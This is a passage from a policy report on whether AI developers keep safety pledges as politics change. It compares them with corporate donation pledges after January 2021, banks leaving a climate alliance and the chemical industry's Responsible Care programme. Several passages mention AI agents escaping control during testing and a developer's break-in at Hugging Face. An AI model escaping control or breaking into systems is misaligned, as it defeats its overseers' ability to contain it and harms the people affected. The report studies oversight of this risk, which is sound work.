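| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047; asked California to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements in place of its own rules | Endorsed a strict Illinois bill and four California bills |
| Anthropic | Said SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs after amendments; endorsed SB 53 before it passed | Opposed preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards |
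| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 | Funded state candidates friendly to AI |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported SB 1047; the company sued California over a law on training data | Continued its challenges to state AI laws |

OpenAI made the clearest reversal, but it still wanted a national standard. Under Chris Lehane's "reverse federalism", the company could endorse a state law and later support replacing it without contradicting itself.

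xAI's record is less of a reversal than it looks, because the laws concern different things. SB 1047 dealt with catastrophic risk. The law it challenged in December 2025 makes companies disclose their training data, which xAI called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

### Keeping the pledge while removing the law

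A company can fully follow its safety framework while it, its executives or its investors fund a campaign to repeal SB 53. If the campaign succeeds, the company can leave the framework online unchanged without breaking a promise, but the state could no longer fine it for breaking one later. Anyone judging a pledge should therefore consider what the company and its backers say about the law that enforces it, as well as whether the company has kept the pledge so far.

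Leading the Future, which funded both parties, campaigned for a national law that would preempt state AI laws. Such a law could remove state penalties for breaking safety promises. For a donor that wanted fewer penalties, it would also last longer than access to one president, because a later president could not reverse it alone.

Preemption could leave some legal routes open. The 2025 proposal exempted laws that treat AI like any other product or service, so it would probably have blocked SB 53 but left ordinary consumer protection law in place. Federal securities law would also have remained in force. Companies would then still have been liable for lying about their safety practices, but not for abandoning a framework they had meant to follow.

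The industry replies that one national standard would be better than many state ones. Developers release the same model across the country, so the strictest state can in effect regulate everyone, including people who could not vote for its legislators. If an agent escapes, working out which state's deadlines and definitions apply could distract engineers from containing it. Unlike the states, the federal government also has intelligence on foreign hackers and weapons. California accepted part of this argument in SB 53, which barred its cities and counties from regulating frontier models. Newsom, too, defended state action partly by citing "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

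The argument is stronger for AI regulation in general than for frontier safety laws. States have passed very different rules on chatbots, hiring and medical uses, but New York deliberately brought its rules on catastrophic risk close to California's. A developer can largely satisfy both states by writing one framework and meeting the shorter deadline. Compliance costs would grow if other states took different approaches.

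Uniform rules can also be strongly enforced. Congress could make the duties in SB 53 national, raise the penalties, and let state attorneys general sue under the federal law, as they already can under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. A company that mainly wants consistency should be willing to accept that arrangement, so one that objects to state enforcement probably wants more than uniform rules.

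The November election made Congress less likely to remove state penalties and put little in their place, because such a law would have to pass a Democratic House and Senate. A strict national law would still face Trump's veto. For now, the number of enforceable state laws is still growing, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect two days before the new Congress meets.

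## Pledges in other industries when the politics changed

AI companies made their first joint safety promises in July 2023, and only one change of president has tested them since. Companies in other industries have been making public promises under pressure for much longer, and researchers have studied what those companies did after the pressure eased or the government changed.

### Donations after the attack on the Capitol

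On 6 January 2021 a mob stormed the US Capitol in a failed attempt to overturn Donald Trump's election defeat. The same day, 139 Republicans in the House and 8 in the Senate voted against certifying Joe Biden's victory. CNN then surveyed 280 Fortune 500 companies whose PACs had given to these objectors. Thirty-six said they would stop giving to the objectors, 87 paused all federal donations, and 157 made no promise.

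*Can Stakeholders Mobilize Businesses for the Protection of Democracy?* (Li and DiSalvo 2022) examines why the companies reacted differently. It uses past donations to estimate the politics of each company's PAC and employees. For customers and other outsiders, it uses whether the company's Twitter followers also followed the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren or the Republican senator Ted Cruz. Companies whose employees and followers leaned Democratic were more likely to single out the objectors. Companies whose PAC donations had tended to follow changes in control of the House were no more likely to make a pledge, which counts against the idea that companies made pledges to win over the new Democratic majority.

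The 36 companies that pledged to stop donating to the objectors specifically kept their word almost perfectly through September 2021, when the study ended. The 87 that paused all donations avoided the objectors for the first three months of the year, then gradually resumed. Many had promised only a pause, so resuming did not necessarily break a pledge. Li and DiSalvo also looked for workarounds, such as money sent through politicians' secondary committees or bundled employee donations, and found no systematic use of them.

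Fewer companies kept their pledges after that. The watchdog group CREW tracked a longer list of 249 companies that had suspended donations to the objectors. The table combines figures from CREW's *Corporations have given over $100 million to the Sedition Caucus* and *Corporate America has largely abandoned its post-January 6 promises on democracy*.

| Date | Companies still withholding money | Who held power |
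|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 249 | Democrats taking over the presidency and Senate, and keeping the House |
| End of 2022 | 65 | Democrats held the presidency and both chambers |
| August 2024 | 37 | Biden, a Republican House and a Democratic Senate |
| Mid-2025 | 15 | Trump and a Republican Congress |

Three quarters of the companies had resumed giving to objectors before Republicans took over the House in January 2023. A change of government cannot have caused those reversals, though some companies may have been preparing for one. The remaining companies resumed faster around Trump's return. Of the 65 that had held out until 2023, 28 resumed in the next year and a half, and 22 of the other 37 resumed in about a year after that. General Mills kept its pledge for four years, then gave $1,000 to an objector in March 2025, two months after the inauguration. But Biogen resumed in October 2024,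 before the election.

The objectors also became more useful to corporate donors. Jason Smith received $1.38 million from corporate and industry PACs in 2022 and $2.1 million in 2023, when he became chairman of the House committee that writes tax law. The increase is consistent with Teso's finding that corporate leaders give more to politicians who join committees relevant to their business.

The wording of a pledge affected whether a company could abandon it without breaking it. Microsoft's *Changes to political giving* (2021) promised to withhold money from the objectors only "for the duration of the 2022 election cycle". When Microsoft resumed donating after that, CREW counted it among the companies that had reversed course, although it had kept its promise. The insurer Cigna had said it would stop supporting officials who "hindered a peaceful transition of power". Three months later it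 argued that a vote in Congress was by definition part of that transition, according to Popular Information's *Five years later, these 10 corporations still aren’t funding election deniers* (2026). OpenAI similarly relied on ambiguous wording when the Midas Project accused it of breaking its safety framework. Comcast had no such excuse. It had plainly promised to suspend donations to those who voted against certification, but later gave them hundreds of thousands of dollars.

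Whirlpool closed its PAC in 2023, so it could no longer use it to break its promise. Schelling recommended removing one's own options in this way. But announcing such a step is not enough. According to CREW, Hewlett Packard said it would close its PAC and then gave to objectors instead.

Keeping these pledges cost the companies little money. Li and DiSalvo estimated that the average objector would lose about $47,875 over two years if the 36 companies kept their pledges. That comes to roughly $7 million for all 147 objectors, or less than $200,000 of PAC money per company. But the companies risked losing access to politicians, and most of them ended the pledge for that reason.

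### How quickly donors return after a shock

The January 2021 record cannot show how long companies would have withheld donations if they had made no pledges. *The Price of Political Ties* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2026) studied corporate PACs' donations to House candidates after fatal school shootings and mass shootings, a case without pledges. Such attacks suddenly make it embarrassing to fund politicians whom the public associates with opposition to gun control.

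The researchers analyzed donations from 2000 to 2024 using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in donations where a shooting occurred with the change over the same period where none did. Suppose PACs cut their donations to one group of candidates from $10,000 to $4,000 after a shooting, while donations to similar candidates elsewhere fell from $10,000 to $9,000. The method would attribute $5,000 of the $6,000 fall to the shooting, because donations also fell by $1,000 elsewhere. The design is "staggered" because the shootings happened at different times. Its results depend on the assumption that donations in both places would have changed by the same amount without the shooting.

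After fatal school shootings in competitive districts, corporate PACs' donations to Republican candidates fell by 70.3%, then returned to their previous level within nine months. The PACs did not give more to Democrats in the meantime. Donations to Republicans also fell by 60.9% in safe Democratic districts, but they did not fall in safe Republican districts, where the Republican would almost certainly win and remain useful to donors. The effect was stronger for companies that sell more to consumers.

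Baldwin and colleagues conclude that companies treat a political tie as a liability only while the public is paying attention. Research on hedging suggests that companies gain most from long relationships with politicians, which would also explain why they withdraw and then return. A pause of a few months protects a company's reputation without ending the relationship.

If attention to AI fades at the same speed, the pressure that followed OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 will be largely gone by April 2027, a few months into the new Congress. The pressure may last longer, because several lawsuits over the attack are pending, companies keep disclosing new incidents, and people who worry about their jobs or a nearby data centre have a continuing reason to pay attention. Still, a promise a company makes in the weeks after an incident deserves less trust than one it still keeps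 a year later.

### Banks leave a climate alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 under the United Nations Environment Programme. Its members aimed to cut the carbon emissions their loans and investments supported and help bring net emissions to zero by 2050. At its peak it had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

American banks began leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance soon after Trump won the November 2024 election on a promise to expand oil and gas production. Goldman Sachs, Citi, JP Morgan and Morgan Stanley were among them, and by September 2025 the six largest American banks had all left. The alliance tried to keep its remaining members by loosening its requirements. In April 2025 it issued guidance that gave banks more flexibility (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025),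 and in August it proposed to end membership and only publish guidance. The remaining banks voted for this, and on 3 October the alliance announced that it was closing immediately.

A change in political power explains these departures better than it explains the January 2021 reversals, but the banks may have been responding to a legal threat more than to the new president's views. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that some American lawmakers alleged that membership breached antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Analysts quoted in NTD's *As Banks Quit UN Climate Alliance* (2025) thought the banks might have left to avoid legal action, without changing their minds about climate change. HSBC and UBS, which are based in Europe, also left.

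It is less clear whether the banks kept their own climate targets. Most of those that left said they remained committed to their internal targets for reducing emissions, according to finews.asia's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down*. *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*, published by the Sierra Club, an environmental group, describes American banks as giving up targets as well as memberships. Both accounts can be true if some banks kept targets that others dropped. A bank outside the alliance can also revise its target without answering to other members, much as an AI company can revise its own safety framework.

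The threat of antitrust action raised B, the gain from breaking a pledge in the earlier formula, because a bank could avoid legal risk by leaving. In 2026, Anthropic faced a comparable choice over its restrictions on military use and kept them.

AI companies could face the same antitrust problem. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that developers agree on common limits for their models, and an agreement between rivals to hold back products might draw the same allegation. The September accord is safer for now because Trump signed it, but his signature would not prevent a later administration or a private plaintiff from objecting to a stricter agreement.

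### The chemical industry's promise to improve

The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply over the previous decade, particularly after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to join the programme. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not state how much pollution a company had to cut. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check its work.

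King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. The association had by then expelled nobody for falling short, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox used a federal register in which American factories must report their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

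The firms that joined were dirtier than comparable firms, and they then improved more slowly than firms outside the programme. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence that membership did not help than that it did harm. Over the same years, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions even though firms that had promised nothing were doing at least as well.

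King and Lenox thought membership worked as a "smoke screen", because outsiders could no longer easily tell careful firms from careless ones. The programme did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after it began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. Members therefore had a reason to keep the programme whether or not it reduced pollution.

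The results for accidents are more encouraging. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) covered 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction less than a quarter as large, though even that implied savings of $180 million a year. Firms may have followed the safety codes more carefully than the pollution codes because an explosion destroys their own plant, while much of the damage from pollution falls on other people. AI companies may likewise be more likely to keep promises to test models for embarrassing faults, which benefits the developer, than promises to delay a profitable model, which mostly benefits everyone else.

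From 2005 the association required members to obtain certification from an outside body, which let researchers test whether audits make a voluntary programme effective. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents over the same period. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but neither suggests that certification made the programme much more effective.

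The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members' hazardous air pollution has fallen by 6% since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 of their facilities undergo outside audits. These industry figures do not show whether members perform better than companies outside the Responsible Care programme, which was the comparison that mattered in the 1990s.

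These results are a warning about the September accord. Its main advance over the 2023 commitments is that each company must hire an auditor. King and Lenox had recommended "explicit sanctions" administered by "informed outsiders". An auditor may be an informed outsider, but the accord contains no sanctions. King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's self-regulation, which other research had judged highly successful. The nuclear industry's body twice showed its assessment of a member to the federal nuclear regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

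### Promising just enough to prevent a law

Companies may regulate themselves because they fear that the government will do it more strictly. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of this idea. In the model, the public would gain from a strict law but must spend time and money organising to get one. If companies voluntarily provide enough of what the law would achieve, the remaining benefit no longer justifies a campaign.

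Suppose, for example, that a law would bring the public benefits worth 100 and that campaigning for it would cost 40, so the public would gain 60 by campaigning. If companies voluntarily provide benefits worth 60, the law would add only 40. That would just cover the cost of the campaign, so the public has no reason to start one. The public ends up with 60 either way, and the companies avoid the stricter law.

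If a government hostile to regulation takes office and the cost of a successful campaign rises to 80, companies need to provide only 20 to prevent a law. If the cost passes 100, they need to provide nothing. The model predicts that voluntary efforts will shrink when a law becomes less likely, even if the danger stays the same. Maxwell and colleagues found supporting evidence in data on toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their emissions when membership rose.

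The model fits an investment in cleaner equipment better than it fits a promise. When the campaign for a law ends, a company cannot easily recover the money it spent on a filter, but it can revise a pledge. Companies could therefore make generous pledges while a law seems likely and cut them back once legislators lose interest. Protections a company has already built, such as Anthropic's filters against weapons-related requests, should last longer than its promises about future models.

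Voluntary programmes can also make a law less likely by persuading people that it is no longer needed. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments with voters, activists and government officials on environmental policy. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The accord might therefore have reassured people more if Microsoft and Amazon had signed it. But many Americans distrusted AI companies' precautions before the accord, and the Democrats who won in November have not promised to let the industry regulate itself.

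### How far the comparison with AI holds

The main reason to expect AI developers to do better is that there are fewer of them. Six companies signed the accord, compared with about 160 in Responsible Care by 1996 and nearly 150 in the banking alliance at its peak. Members of a small group can watch one another more easily, and each has more to lose if the arrangement collapses. The nuclear industry also had few companies, but regulation limited the competition between them. AI developers compete intensely, so if one company breaks a promise, the other five can quickly find the same promise harder to keep.

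AI companies' conduct is much harder to measure. King and Lenox could compare thousands of plants because a law required factories to report their emissions, and they warned that such a study would be nearly impossible in many industries. No public register shows how well a developer protects its model weights or how often its agents escape control during testing. California now requires reports of some serious incidents, but not of many escapes that injure nobody. Better measurement would help but would not be enough by itself. Anyone could look up companies' political donations after January 2021, and most of the companies that had paused theirs still resumed them.

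AI companies can also lose far more by keeping their promises. Withholding PAC money from some politicians had almost no effect on a large company's sales, yet only 15 of 249 companies were still doing it after four years. A developer that delays a leading model could lose customers, investors and staff. But the donation pledges had little connection with the companies' own products, while an AI company that causes a disaster may lose its business, so it has its own reason to be careful, as chemical companies had with accidents.

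Slow correction of failed pledges is more dangerous in AI because the possible harm is larger. The chemical industry ran Responsible Care for about fifteen years before it required outside certification, and researchers needed years of emissions data to find that members were doing no better than other firms. Bhopal showed that a single chemical accident can kill thousands, but much of the industry's pollution built up gradually, and companies could still reduce it after a programme had failed. If an AI developer quietly dropped a safeguard against biological weapons, the first clear evidence could be an attack.
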